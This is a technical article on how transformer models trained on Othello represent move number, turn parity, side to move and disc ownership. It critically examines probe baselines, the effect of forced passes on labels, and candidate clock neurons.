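# How transformer models represent move count, turn parity and time in game play

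## Probing for move number, parity and side to move

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, who take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour.

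In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer, to continue lists of Othello moves with a legal next move. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, and this one reads each move as a single token, much as a language model reads a word. The lists name the squares but not who played on them. A square that is legal for black is often illegal for white, so the model needs information about whose turn it is to predict legal moves. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property off a model's internal activations. A probe can easily score well on whose turn it is, but a high score can reveal very little about what the model computes, because most of the answer is already available at the input.

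### Labels that nearly coincide

The move number, n, is how many discs the players have placed since the start of the game. Parity is whether n is odd or even. The side to move is the player, black or white, who plays next. Black moves first, so as long as the players alternate, black is to move whenever n is even, and parity and side to move are equivalent labels.

Forced passes can make parity give the wrong side to move. A player with no legal move loses the turn, and the opponent plays again. Suppose black has just placed the 51st disc and white has no legal reply. Black then places the 52nd disc as well, and white is to move at n = 52, where parity alone would give black. In general, if the game has seen k passes, black is to move exactly when n + k is even, so parity alone is wrong whenever k is odd. Such positions are "out of step", and another pass brings the game back into step.

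Differences in how papers number moves can cause confusion. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) assigns black the turn at odd timesteps, which looks like the reverse of the rule above. But it numbers the first move zero, so timestep 1 is the position after two moves, and the two rules agree. Both hold only while nobody has passed. A probe trained on parity labels can at best learn to predict parity, even if it is described as a probe for side to move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) more safely replays every game through a rules engine and takes the side to move from the engine rather than from the parity of the move index.

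### From activations to a score

With the labels fixed, the researcher runs the model over a large set of games and records the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Othello-GPT has one such vector of 512 numbers at each position in the move list, after each layer. A linear probe turns the vector x into probabilities by the formula

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where W holds one row of weights for each possible answer and the softmax function rescales the resulting scores so that they are positive and sum to one. Li and colleagues used this form for the board, with three answers (black, white, empty) for each square. The side to move has only two answers, and the formula reduces to

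p(black to move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_black − w_white) · x))

so that all that matters is a single direction in the 512-dimensional space, the difference between the two rows. The researcher fits a separate W at each layer, since the same information may lie along different directions at different depths.

The probe should then be tested on games it has not seen, so the way the data are split matters. Li and colleagues pooled all their pairs of activation and square label and split the pool at random, 8 to 2, so neighbouring positions from one game can end up in both the training and test sets. Cao and colleagues split by game, which keeps each game entirely in one set. The difference is probably small for the state of an ordinary square. It could be larger for passes, because after a player passes, every later position in that game is out of step with the usual turn parity until the next pass.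 Training on half of those positions can therefore reveal the shift that applies to the other half.

A probe's score also needs a baseline. Li and colleagues compared their probes with a constant guess of "empty", which is right about 53% of the time, and with probes on a copy of the network that still had its random starting weights. Linear board probes erred on 26.7% to 28.9% of squares in the untrained network and on 20.4% to 23.1% in the network trained on random games, so training reduced the error by only a few percentage points. Even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input, and a probe can decode it.

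### What the probes find

The most direct probe of position in the move sequence used a model trained on a smaller, 6×6 version of the game. The model had about 6 million parameters and learned from 2 million random games without passes. Its top prediction was legal 99.97% of the time. A linear probe with four yes-or-no outputs identified whether a position was first, odd, even or last in the sequence. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward step, in which units called neurons work on each position separately. The probe was 100% accurate from the middle of layer 0, between these two steps, through layer 6.

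The same model, like others of the GPT-2 type, has position embeddings, which are learned vectors for each place in the list that the model adds to the move tokens at the input. These vectors seemed to record parity from the start, and nearby positions had more similar vectors than distant ones. But on a sample game, position in the list was no longer readable from the original embedding directions by the input to layer 2, while the freshly trained probe still identified first, odd, even and last positions without error.

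The model may rewrite its position signal into a compressed form and discard the original, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The original signal's loss of readability was judged from a picture, without a score. Each layer also adds to the residual stream, so the old position vector stays in the sum unless some layer writes its negative. Overlap with other features could make the old directions just as hard to read. A trained probe can choose a direction that avoids this overlap, but a raw embedding vector cannot. Projecting a middle layer onto the input embeddings may therefore miss a position signal that is still there.

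The first-position output helped explain an attention head in layer 2 of the 6×6 model. This head attends to the move on square D5 or, if nobody has played there yet, to the first position in the list. So the model uses at least that part of the position signal, which a probe score alone could not have shown. The first position is a special case, however. Cao and colleagues found that the residual vector there has a length of about 300 in the full-size Othello-GPT, compared with about 23 everywhere else, so almost any probe could identify it.

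The main result for side to move on the full 8×8 board comes from Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Baldwin trained a model of the same architecture on 5 million random games, recorded its activations on 10,000 games and fitted a probe at each layer to classify positions as "black to play" or "white to play". The probes quickly passed 99% accuracy. Baldwin expected an explicit turn signal because players sometimes pass, which makes the parity of the move list an imperfect guide to whose turn it is.

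Baldwin also noticed that the "black to play" and "white to play" directions were nearly negatives of each other. This reflects how two-class probes are trained more than anything specific to Othello-GPT. In ordinary gradient training, each step subtracts from one row of W whatever it adds to the other, so the rows end up nearly opposite for any two-class label.

### Why 99% proves little

A linear probe could decode parity from the input alone, before the first layer has run. At that point the residual vector is the sum of one token vector and one position vector. Othello-GPT has about 60 token vectors and 59 position vectors in a space of 512 dimensions. A parity probe needs a weight vector whose dot product is 0 with every token vector, +1 with every even position vector and −1 with every odd one. That gives about 120 linear equations in 512 unknowns, which have an exact solution as long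 as the vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors in so large a space practically always are. The solution does not depend on what parity means, so the same argument gives a perfect linear probe for whether the move number is prime.

An untrained network should therefore pass a parity test at its input too, and comparison with an untrained network, which weakened the evidence from the linear board probes, would weaken the evidence from this one more. On the 6×6 board, where nobody passes, the side to move depends only on the position in the move list. A score of 100% there shows that the information is still present at layer 6, but cannot show that the model computed anything.

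Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a general way to put such scores in proportion. The "floor" is the accuracy that some simple, declared part of the input already gives. The "ceiling" is the accuracy that the whole input could give, and the gap between the two is the "headroom". A probe's result is then the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

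Garg's Othello example shows how much this can change. A floor that uses only which player placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes, reaches 80% accuracy on the board. The linear black/white/empty probe reaches 74%, which might have seemed a partial success but is below the floor, giving a U of −0.30. When the labels say which discs belong to the player about to move, a linear probe reaches 99% against a floor of 81% and recovers 92% of the headroom.

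The same calculation works for side to move, with parity as the baseline. The moves and the rules together determine who plays next, so the maximum accuracy is 100%. If parity predicts the wrong player in a fraction q of all positions, its accuracy is 1 − q, and a probe can improve on it by at most q.

Suppose q is about 1%, as it would be if one game in ten had a single pass with six of its sixty moves still to come (0.1 × 6/60). In a set of 10,000 games with 59 positions each, 5,900 of the 590,000 positions would then be out of step. A probe that uses only parity gets all 5,900 wrong and the other 584,100 right, so it scores 99%. A probe that follows the true turn, including passes, but errs at random on 1% of positions of every kind also scores 99%, yet it gets about 5,841 of the 5,900 right. Overall accuracy therefore can't distinguish a probe that has detected forced passes from one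 that has detected only the position embedding.

Overall accuracy can mislead even when it beats the floor. A probe that is right on 99.5% of in-step positions and 80% of out-of-step ones scores 99.3% overall. By Garg's formula, that is about 30% of the headroom, because errors on the many in-step positions offset most of the gain on the few out-of-step ones. Garg advises comparing the raw score directly with the floor when the headroom is small. For the turn, it is better to score the out-of-step positions separately, since a parity-only probe gets 0% on them.

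Passes tend to come late in the game, so positions where parity and side to move are out of step also tend to be late, and they differ from in-step positions in more than the turn. Comparing positions at the same move number controls for this. At n = 54, every position has the same parity, so if black is to move in half of the chosen positions and white in the other half, parity alone predicts the side to move with exactly 50% accuracy. In their study of flipped discs, Cao and colleagues use a similar control for a different purpose, drawing an equal number of cases from each move index because they identify the index as the strongest nuisance variable in their data.

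Their probe for illegal moves comes closer to testing whether the model represents whose turn it is. They train a linear classifier to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: a move onto an occupied square, a move that captures nothing for either player, and a move that only the opponent could legally make. The classifier can recognise the last kind only if the activations reflect whose turn it is in some form. All the candidates in a comparison follow the same opening list and differ in one move, so the classifier cannot use the move number to tell the classes apart. On unseen games it is right 77.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. This is decent evidence that whose turn it is affects how the model represents legality. However, the score pools positions before and after passes, so it doesn't show whether the model tracks the actual side to move or only the parity of the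 move number.

Baldwin also reports a single figure, 99%, for all positions and none for those where parity fails to predict the side to move. When Baldwin pushed activations along the turn direction, the predicted moves largely switched sides. This shows that the model uses something that lies along that direction, but a pure parity signal would produce the same result.

### How the games record passes

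Out-of-step positions occur only if the dataset omits passes, because the parity of the move list then gives the wrong side to move after the first pass. If each pass has its own token, the list has length n + k after n moves and k passes. Its parity then always gives the side to move, so a turn probe cannot improve on parity.

Li and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place a disc, with none for a pass. The version of their model that Cao and colleagues study has 61 tokens, and token 0 stands for a pass. Although the vocabulary includes this token, none of the 990,623 random games in Cao and colleagues' corpus contains it. When a player forfeits a turn, the move list shows two moves in a row by the same colour.

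Every game in that corpus runs to exactly 60 moves, which also affects the pass rate, because games that ended early when neither side could move are missing. Cao and colleagues also exclude positions where a player must forfeit a turn from their move classification, because their rules engine handles them differently. This is reasonable for their question, but if the pipeline is reused to study whose turn it is, it drops the position where parity first fails, though later positions from the same game remain.

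It is less clear how Baldwin's data record passes. The report lists 61 tokens, including "1 token for passing", but also argues that the length of the input does not settle whose turn it is, because a forced pass leaves one colour placing two pieces in a row. Both statements can be true only if the token exists and the games do not use it. Two other details suggest the same. Baldwin relabels each board from the mover's point of view and warns that this is subtler than switching every other state. That warning would be odd if every pass had its own place in the sequence, because the turns would then alternate. Baldwin also kept the original architecture, which takes at most 59 tokens of input, so a full game of 60 moves with its passes written out would not fit.

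Baldwin's games probably leave passes unmarked. The report doesn't confirm this, but searching the training files for the pass token would quickly show whether it is true. If passes are marked, the 99% result is only about parity. If they are unmarked, the result still means little until someone counts the positions where the side to move no longer matches the parity of the move number.

Positions after an unmarked pass are worth testing because the model cannot rely on its place in the move list to get the turn right. It must either use the board and the rules to work out that a player had no legal move some turns ago, or infer the turn from a later move that only one colour could have played. A turn probe that did well on these positions would be reading the result of that computation.

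### Reading the exact move number

The 6×6 probe returns odd or even, and Baldwin's returns black or white. A probe for the move number itself would need one class for each value of n, or a regression that outputs n directly. Like the other two, it could succeed on the position embeddings alone, by the counting argument above. It could also use the number of occupied squares, a source that parity lacks. Every Othello move fills one empty square and no move empties one, so n always equals the number of occupied squares minus the four starting discs. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played, and in the 6×6 model a linear probe identifies empty squares with 99.99% accuracy by the middle of layer 1. Adding up such read-outs over the board gives an estimate of n, so a move-number probe may only be measuring how many discs are on the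 board.

As a baseline for the board probes, Baldwin used the most common state of each square at each turn of the game, reasoning that sequence length is probably easy to extract from the activations. The exact move number can be worked out from the board, and knowing it helps predict the board.

Parity is harder than move number to recover from a disc count. A linear probe can only split a single quantity at one threshold, and no threshold separates 1, 3, 5 from 2, 4, 6. If a linear probe finds parity in the early layers, either the position embeddings supplied it or the model computed it with a nonlinear step. Parity is therefore a better sign than move number that a model uses position information.

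A transformer does not strictly need position embeddings to track how far a game has progressed. Each position in Othello-GPT can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so an early layer can mark the first position as the only one with a single token available to it. A later head that spreads its attention evenly over the t positions so far then receives 1/t of that mark, a signal that indicates the move number. This signal is hard to use for parity near the end of a game, because the model would have to tell odd from even using very small differences, such as the change of about 0.0004 between the 50th and 51st positions. A model retrained without position embeddings could probably still track the rough stage of play, either from this signal or by counting discs. Whether it could also track parity late in the game is an open but testable question.

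## Separating whose turn it is from the colour of the discs

A neuron that activates on every other move may be responding to the discs rather than to whose turn it is. Othello-GPT represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, not by whether it is black or white. Each move passes the turn to the other player, so every disc that keeps its colour switches between "mine" and "theirs". Discs flipped by the move stay "theirs", because they belonged to the opponent before the move and belong to the new opponent after it. A component that responds to these labels can therefore alternate with the turn.

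### How the own/opponent encoding came to light

Nanda found the encoding in 2023 while looking for the parts of the model that determine whether it treats a particular square as legal (*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*). Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which made the square C0 illegal instead of legal (Nanda numbers the squares from 0). Copying only the activation of neuron 1393 in layer 5 from the original run into the altered one recovered about 75% of the difference in C0's score.

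To see what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and examined the 30 where the neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the colours the other way round. Nanda had also noticed that some neurons fired on every other move, but on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. Both patterns made sense once Nanda relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. In the neuron's top positions, D1 then always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held one of the player's own. With C0 empty, the player could capture the disc on D1 diagonally by placing a disc on C0, trapping it between C0 and E2.

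Suppose that C0 stays empty, D1 stays white and E2 stays black from move n = 20 to n = 23. Black is to move at n = 20 and n = 22, so D1 is an opponent's disc, E2 is the mover's own, and the neuron fires. White is to move at n = 21 and n = 23, so the labels swap and the neuron does not fire. If D1 were black and E2 white, the neuron would fire at n = 21 and n = 23 instead.

So an alternating neuron need not be a parity neuron. A clock neuron, whose activation follows the move number, would fire on the same moves in every game. When a neuron's activation is averaged separately over odd and even moves across many games, the two averages will differ for a parity neuron but should be nearly equal for neuron 1393 if the two colour patterns are about equally common.

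The interpretation of neuron 1393 as a detector for a diagonal pattern is good but incomplete. Nanda found the pattern in nearly all positions where the neuron was highly active, but the neuron's activation was also negative in many positions that had the pattern. The probe directions for the board accounted for 64% of the neuron's input weights. Something else probably also affects when it fires.

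Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules of this kind across whole layers. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of each square (mine, yours or empty), the latest move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5 the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

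They also switched off the neurons that matched one capture pattern and measured the probability of the square that the pattern made legal. For squares outside the middle 4×4, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the square legal. The model evidently uses these neurons, though in most cases other components kept the probability from falling that far. The trees had no black/white inputs, so the results don't show how much worse a description by colour would fit. For neuron 1393, such a description would need the side to move as an extra input and two separate colour patterns.

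### Why a linear probe misses the colours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested how changing the labels from black and white to own and opponent affects a probe's accuracy. At its best layer, a linear probe for black, white and empty classified 75.0% of squares correctly. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer and the same labels reached 98.7%. A linear probe for own, opponent and empty reached 99.6%. Li and colleagues had seen a similar gap between linear and non-linear colour probes and concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

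The gap has a simpler explanation. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. With black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is c = s × p:

| Side to move (p) | Owner of the disc (s) | Colour (c = s × p) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | Black (+1) |
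| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | Black (+1) |

The disc is black when s and p agree and white when they differ, so colour is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two, which no linear readout of s and p can compute. Suppose a linear probe computes the score a·s + b·p + d and classifies the disc as black when the score is positive. The two black cases (s = p = 1 and s = p = −1) require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding these gives d > 0. The two white cases (s = −1, p = 1 and s = 1, p = −1) require −a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, and adding these gives d < 0, which contradicts d > 0.

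A linear rule can still get three of the four rows right, for example by answering "black" only when black is to move and the disc is the mover's own. But probes are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, rather than to maximise the number of correct answers. If the four rows are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with both s and p, and the loss is lowest when a, b and d are all zero. The trained probe then gives each colour a probability of one half.

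This predicts the score of a linear black/white/empty probe. After n moves, 60 − n of the 64 squares are empty. Averaged over n = 1 to 59, that is 30 squares, or 46.9% of the board. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would be right on

46.9% + ½ × 53.1% = 73.4%

of squares, close to the observed 75.0%. The same count suggests that the figure of about 53% that Li and colleagues give for always guessing "empty" is the error rate of that guess, not its accuracy.

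The side to move could account for the remaining gap, because a player who has just moved has gained discs and so tends to own slightly more than half of those on the board. If a move flips two discs on average, the mover gains three discs and the opponent loses two, a swing of five. The mover is then ahead by 2.5 discs after moving, provided neither side has a lasting lead. With 34 discs on the board, the average over the game, the mover owns 18.25 discs, or 53.7%. Always predicting the latest mover's colour, which depends on p alone, raises a linear probe's total score to about 75.4%. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues scored 79.6%, which requires getting about 62% of the colours right, so it must have used some further cue, perhaps that certain squares tend to hold a particular colour.

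None of these scores is close to the 86.7% that a linear probe would reach if it got three of the four rows right. The low scores show that colour can't be read from a single direction for each square, but they don't show that the model represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda and colleagues list an accuracy of 90.9% for the own/opponent probe at the model's input, where both colour probes score about 63%. The own/opponent figure probably comes from after the first layer, because the input vector at each position contains only the latest move and its place in the list, which is far too little to identify 90.9% of the board. Comparing these probes layer by layer therefore takes more care, but the comparison of their best layers isn't affected.

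### Probes trained on one player's turns

When the same player is always to move, p is constant, and colour and ownership are the same up to a sign, so a linear colour probe should work. Nanda removed games with passes, left out the first and last five moves of each game, and trained one probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both probes used the labels black, white and empty. Nanda counts from zero, so "odd" means that black is to move. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own half of the positions.

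The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves once Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" labels, though it was less accurate in the corners. On black's turns, the probe learns a direction that separates the mover's discs from the opponent's, and it labels the mover's discs black. On white's turns, the same direction still picks out the mover's discs, which are now white. Without the swap, the probe would mislabel nearly every disc but still identify the empty squares.

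The transfer is evidence against the model having two unrelated codes for the board, one for black's turns and one for white's. Accuracy on each half alone could not rule this out. The probe weights are further evidence, because the odd and even directions were nearly exact opposites. A single colour probe trained on all moves has to fit a direction and its negative at once, and the two cancel.

Nanda and colleagues later replaced the two probes with one by switching the labels on alternate moves. They then tested whether the model uses the directions this probe found. They changed the owner of one disc in each of 1,000 positions by adding the relevant direction to the residual stream at each layer, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

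Li and colleagues used a more elaborate edit, which adjusts the activations until a non-linear colour probe changes its prediction. It did about as well on the same test, with 0.12 errors. This is to be expected even if the model stores only ownership, because the side to move stays the same during an edit, so turning a black disc white also gives it to the other player. The success of colour-based edits is therefore not evidence that the model represents colour.

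### What the non-linear probe may be computing

Nanda suggested that the non-linear probe reads two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and combines them with an exclusive-or. Nanda presented this as speculation. It is certainly within the probe's power, since its hidden units compute ReLU(x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough for each square:

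c = ReLU(s + p) + ReLU(−s − p) − 1

If s and p agree, one unit outputs 2 and the result is +1. If they differ, both units output 0 and the result is −1.

Indirect evidence is consistent with the non-linear probe computing colour from ownership and turn parity. Such a probe should be accurate only where ownership can be decoded accurately, and the accuracies that Nanda and colleagues report follow this pattern. The non-linear colour probe improves through the layers along with the linear own/opponent probe, and its best score is slightly lower. Results from untrained networks also fit this explanation. By the counting argument for position embeddings, parity is available in their activations too, yet Li and colleagues found that a non-linear probe still misclassified about 26% of squares, hardly fewer than a linear one. Access to parity is therefore not enough for a non-linear probe to recover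 colour, and the network must also learn something about the discs during training.

These results don't show that the probe uses this formula, because it could compute colour from other partly processed features. A direct test would be to reverse the turn component of a trained non-linear probe's input while leaving the ownership components alone. If Nanda is right, its predictions should swap black and white on every occupied square and stay the same on empty squares.

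Nanda reports that, before his result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that such a probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected the representation itself to be non-linear. The own/opponent result supports Olah's prediction, whether or not the computation is exactly an exclusive-or.

### Shared structure across squares and models

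A linear probe has a separate set of directions for each square, 64 × 3 = 192 in all, and nothing forces it to distinguish own from opponent in the same way on D1 as on E2. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, from May 2026, tests whether the squares share a common scheme. Its probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label (current player, opponent or empty), and uses the same three label vectors everywhere. A linear map turns the model's activation into a matrix B, and the score for a label on a square is

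score = rᵀBf

This probe uses 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each label vector. It reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the ordinary linear probe has 98,304. The main axis of variation among the label vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other axis separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. The model's activations are therefore compatible with a single contrast between own and opponent discs that applies across the whole board.

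Two-dimensional label vectors are to be expected, because a probe that chooses among three answers depends only on the differences between their scores, which two numbers capture. With 64 numbers for each square vector, the probe would just be the linear probe in another form, as Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge. The evidence for shared structure comes from the smaller version. Its matrix B contains 52 × 2 = 104 numbers, while a standard low-rank compression of the linear probe needs 120 dimensions to reach 99%, so the saving is real but modest.

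The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board, far more than for control probes trained on artificial encodings. Edits made through the shared vectors change the predicted moves almost as intended, but the paper does not claim that the model computes tensor products.

Wong, who trained the 6×6 model discussed in the previous section, found a similar separation in 2025. The directions for "empty" and "theirs minus mine" were close to perpendicular, and the board probe peaked at over 98% in layers 5 and 6. Wong also found a counterpart to neuron 1393 in layer 5. Its weights match F2 empty, F3 theirs and F4 mine, the pattern for a capture along a straight line.

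The position embeddings in Wong's model also seemed to record parity along these directions, so a vector that depends only on a move's place in the list already leans towards "theirs" or "mine". The starting discs may be the reason. For most discs, the model can work out the owner by counting back through the list: if nobody passes, the opponent played the latest disc, the player about to move played the one before, and so on, with captures changing the owners along the way. But the four starting discs are not in the list, and whether one of them belongs to the player about to move depends on its colour and on whether black or white is to play.

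If a starting disc has not changed colour, a position embedding could directly indicate its owner by pointing towards "mine" on one parity and "theirs" on the other. This would also help with any square that tends to hold one colour at a given stage of the game. Wong inferred the alignment from a picture of the similarities between vectors and gives no score for it, so its size is uncertain. If it is substantial, pushing the activations along a turn direction could also change what the model represents about particular discs.

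Several other models appear to use the same kind of encoding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) attributes this to the task, which requires the model to alternate between predicting black's and white's moves as the list grows. Slides by Hazineh and Zhang report linear information about the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses three separate linear probes, for own, enemy and empty squares, to track the board through every layer of an 8-layer model.

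*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers a wider range of architectures, retraining seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It compares their internal features using methods developed for aligning word vectors across languages. A good alignment would show that two models represent the board similarly, but not whether they encode discs by owner or by colour. It is therefore weaker evidence about the own/opponent encoding than a probe trained on those labels.

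### Which player counts as "mine"

"Mine" could mean the player about to move or the player who has just moved. A probe's accuracy cannot reveal which meaning a researcher chose, because switching between them only exchanges two rows of the probe's weights. The choice does matter when someone reuses a direction from another study, since an edit with the wrong sign pushes a disc towards the wrong owner. The main sources all use "mine" or its equivalent for the player about to move:

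| Source | Labels for discs | What identifies the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Mine, theirs | Black discs are "mine" when black is to play |
| Nanda and colleagues | MINE, YOURS | Black discs are MINE at odd timesteps, counted from zero |
| *Tensor Product Representation Probes* | CURRENT, OPPONENT | Black discs are CURRENT when it is black's turn |
| Singh and colleagues | MINE, YOURS | In a rule they quote, discs captured by the latest move become THEIRS |
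| Wong | Mine, theirs | Black discs are "theirs" after black's opening move |

*How GPT learns layer by layer* defines an own disc as one of "my color", which could refer to the player about to move or the player who just moved. The square just played shows which meaning a dataset uses, because it must be "theirs" if "mine" means the player about to move. The probe was about 5 percentage points more accurate on "theirs" than on "mine", which Wong attributed to the latest disc and everything it captured always being "theirs".

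Forced passes complicate these labels. Nanda and colleagues describe their labels as depending on the timestep, with black as MINE at every odd timestep. In out-of-step positions, a label based on parity swaps MINE and YOURS for every disc. If the model follows the true turn, a probe that reads the model correctly will disagree with the label on every occupied square, or about 90% of the board late in the game.

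If 1% of the test positions were out of step and the model followed the true turn, the probe would lose about 0.9 percentage points and could score at most about 99.1%. Nanda and colleagues report 99.6%. Either fewer than about 0.5% of their test positions were out of step, or the model's representation of "mine" at least partly follows parity rather than the actual player to move. Scoring the probe on the out-of-step positions against both parity labels and labels from a rules engine would show which explanation is right.

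## Finding neurons that follow the move number

In 2024, researchers reverse-engineering Othello-GPT noticed neurons whose activation depends more on the move number than on which moves the players chose. They called these clock neurons. They hypothesized that the neurons raise or lower the scores of particular squares according to the stage of the game, since edge and corner squares are rarely legal early on.

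The group reported evidence that clock neurons respond to the position embedding, but their summary does not describe the test. It gives no count of clock neurons and no threshold for identifying them, and it refers readers to a separate report by a group member for examples. The group left open how the model uses these neurons.

### What a clock could be for

The corner A1 is three diagonal steps from D4, the nearest starting disc. Players can only place discs next to occupied squares, so A1 cannot be legal in the first few moves. Edge and corner squares become legal more often as the discs spread outwards, though perhaps not in the last few moves, when most of these squares are full.

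The stage of the game can therefore help the model interpret incomplete evidence. Suppose other neurons detect a partial pattern that is ten times as common when A1 is legal as when it is not. If A1 is legal in one in a thousand early positions, the pattern still leaves the odds at about 100 to 1 against A1 being legal. If A1 is legal in one in six late positions, the same pattern makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour.

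A model that had already computed the board perfectly would gain nothing from this, because the board and the side to move determine which moves are legal. The hypothesis makes most sense if Othello-GPT combines many local rules that are often right but sometimes wrong, which is how the 2024 group interpret the model. That interpretation is not settled. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested and rejected one theory of how the feed-forward layers compute which discs flip, and suggests the result might be mild evidence against the local-rules interpretation.

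A signal for the move number could also help the model use its attention outputs. If a head spreads its attention evenly over t moves, each move gets a weight of 1/t, so the evidence that someone has played on B3 is five times weaker at position 50 than at position 10. A neuron that responds to this evidence needs a threshold that falls as the game goes on, and the move-number signal could lower it.

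A neuron's output weights can help tell these two uses apart. Multiplying them by the model's output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of each square. If the 2024 hypothesis is right, a neuron that is active late in the game should raise the scores of edges and corners relative to other squares. A neuron that only adjusts thresholds inside the model need not show this pattern.

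### Measuring dependence on the move number

A simple way to look for clock neurons is to measure how much of each neuron's variance the move number explains. The researcher runs the model on several thousand games and records the neuron's activation after every move. For each move number n, the researcher then calculates the average activation across games, m_n, and the variance around that average, v_n. The share of variance explained is

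share = variance of m_n / (variance of m_n + average of v_n)

A share of 1 means that the neuron's activation at each move number is the same in every game. A share of 0 means that its average activation is the same at every move number.

Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0 at the first 30 positions and 1 at the other 29, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each average. The variance between move numbers is 0.25 and the variance within them is 0.2² = 0.04. The move number's share of the total variance is 0.25 / 0.29, or about 0.86, so this neuron would clearly count as a clock. If "depends more on the move number than on the moves" refers to variance, the cut-off would be 0.5.

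A neuron can have a high share by tracking either the stage of the game or turn parity. For example, a neuron whose average alternates between 0 and 1 on odd and even moves would also score 0.86. Plotting m_n against n distinguishes parity from the stage of the game. Averaging activations across games mostly removes neurons that alternate because of the own/opponent encoding.

The first position can also inflate the share, because many neurons may respond unusually to the very long residual vector there. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 10 at the first position, but elsewhere depends only on the board, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its share would be about 0.63, even though it carries no information about time after the first move. Leaving out the first position reduces its share to about zero.

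Using many games is also important. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note on the model's first layer, describes a neuron that fires only when someone plays on B3. In the note's main example game, B3 was the 30th move, so the neuron looks like a detector for move 30. In another game, someone plays on B3 at a different point, and the neuron fires then instead. The note finds a neuron of this kind for every square on which players can place a disc. In a plot of one game, each of these neurons would appear to mark a different move number.

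### Neurons that count discs

Every move adds exactly one disc, so after n moves there are always 4 + n discs and 60 − n empty squares. A neuron that counts discs or empty squares has a share of 1 even if it receives no information from the position embedding. Choosing different legal games cannot distinguish such a neuron from one that depends on the position embedding, because the counts after n moves are the same in every game.

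The neuron does not even have to count the whole board. Suppose it counts how many of k chosen squares are empty, and suppose for simplicity that the 60 playable squares fill up in random order. After n moves, each square is empty with probability 1 − n/60. Over the 59 input positions, the average count has a variance of about 0.081k². The variance around that average is about 0.169k(60 − k)/59. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

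share ≈ k / (k + 2.1 × (60 − k)/59)

| Squares counted (k) | Share explained by move number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 1.00 |

A neuron that counts empty squares among only ten squares would therefore score almost the same as the clock in the illustration. In real games, squares near the centre tend to fill early and corners late, so the state of a single square predicts the move number better and the shares would usually be higher. A high share is a good way to find candidate neurons, but it cannot show where their information comes from.

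### Separating the clock from the count

The most direct way to find the source is to split up the neuron's input. In the first layer, after allowing for normalisation, the total input to a neuron with input weights w is

z = w · (token vector) + w · (position vector) + w · (attention output) + bias

The note on blank squares separates the sources of the B3 neuron's input. Nearly all of the input that makes the neuron fire comes from the vector entering the layer, and little comes from attention. The relevant part of that vector is the token embedding rather than the position embedding, as expected for a neuron that detects a particular move. For a clock neuron that responds to the position embedding, the position embedding's contribution should rise and fall with the neuron's activation, and the token embedding should contribute little.

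The attention term can carry information about both earlier moves and their positions, but counting discs would be difficult for a first-layer neuron if the head spreads its attention evenly. If each of the t moves contributes 1 to the count and has a weight of 1/t, the total is t × 1/t = 1, however many moves there are. The layer's feed-forward step must first turn the weak evidence for each square into something closer to a yes or no, which neurons in later layers can then add up. A first-layer neuron that follows the move number is therefore more likely to rely on position information than one in a later layer.

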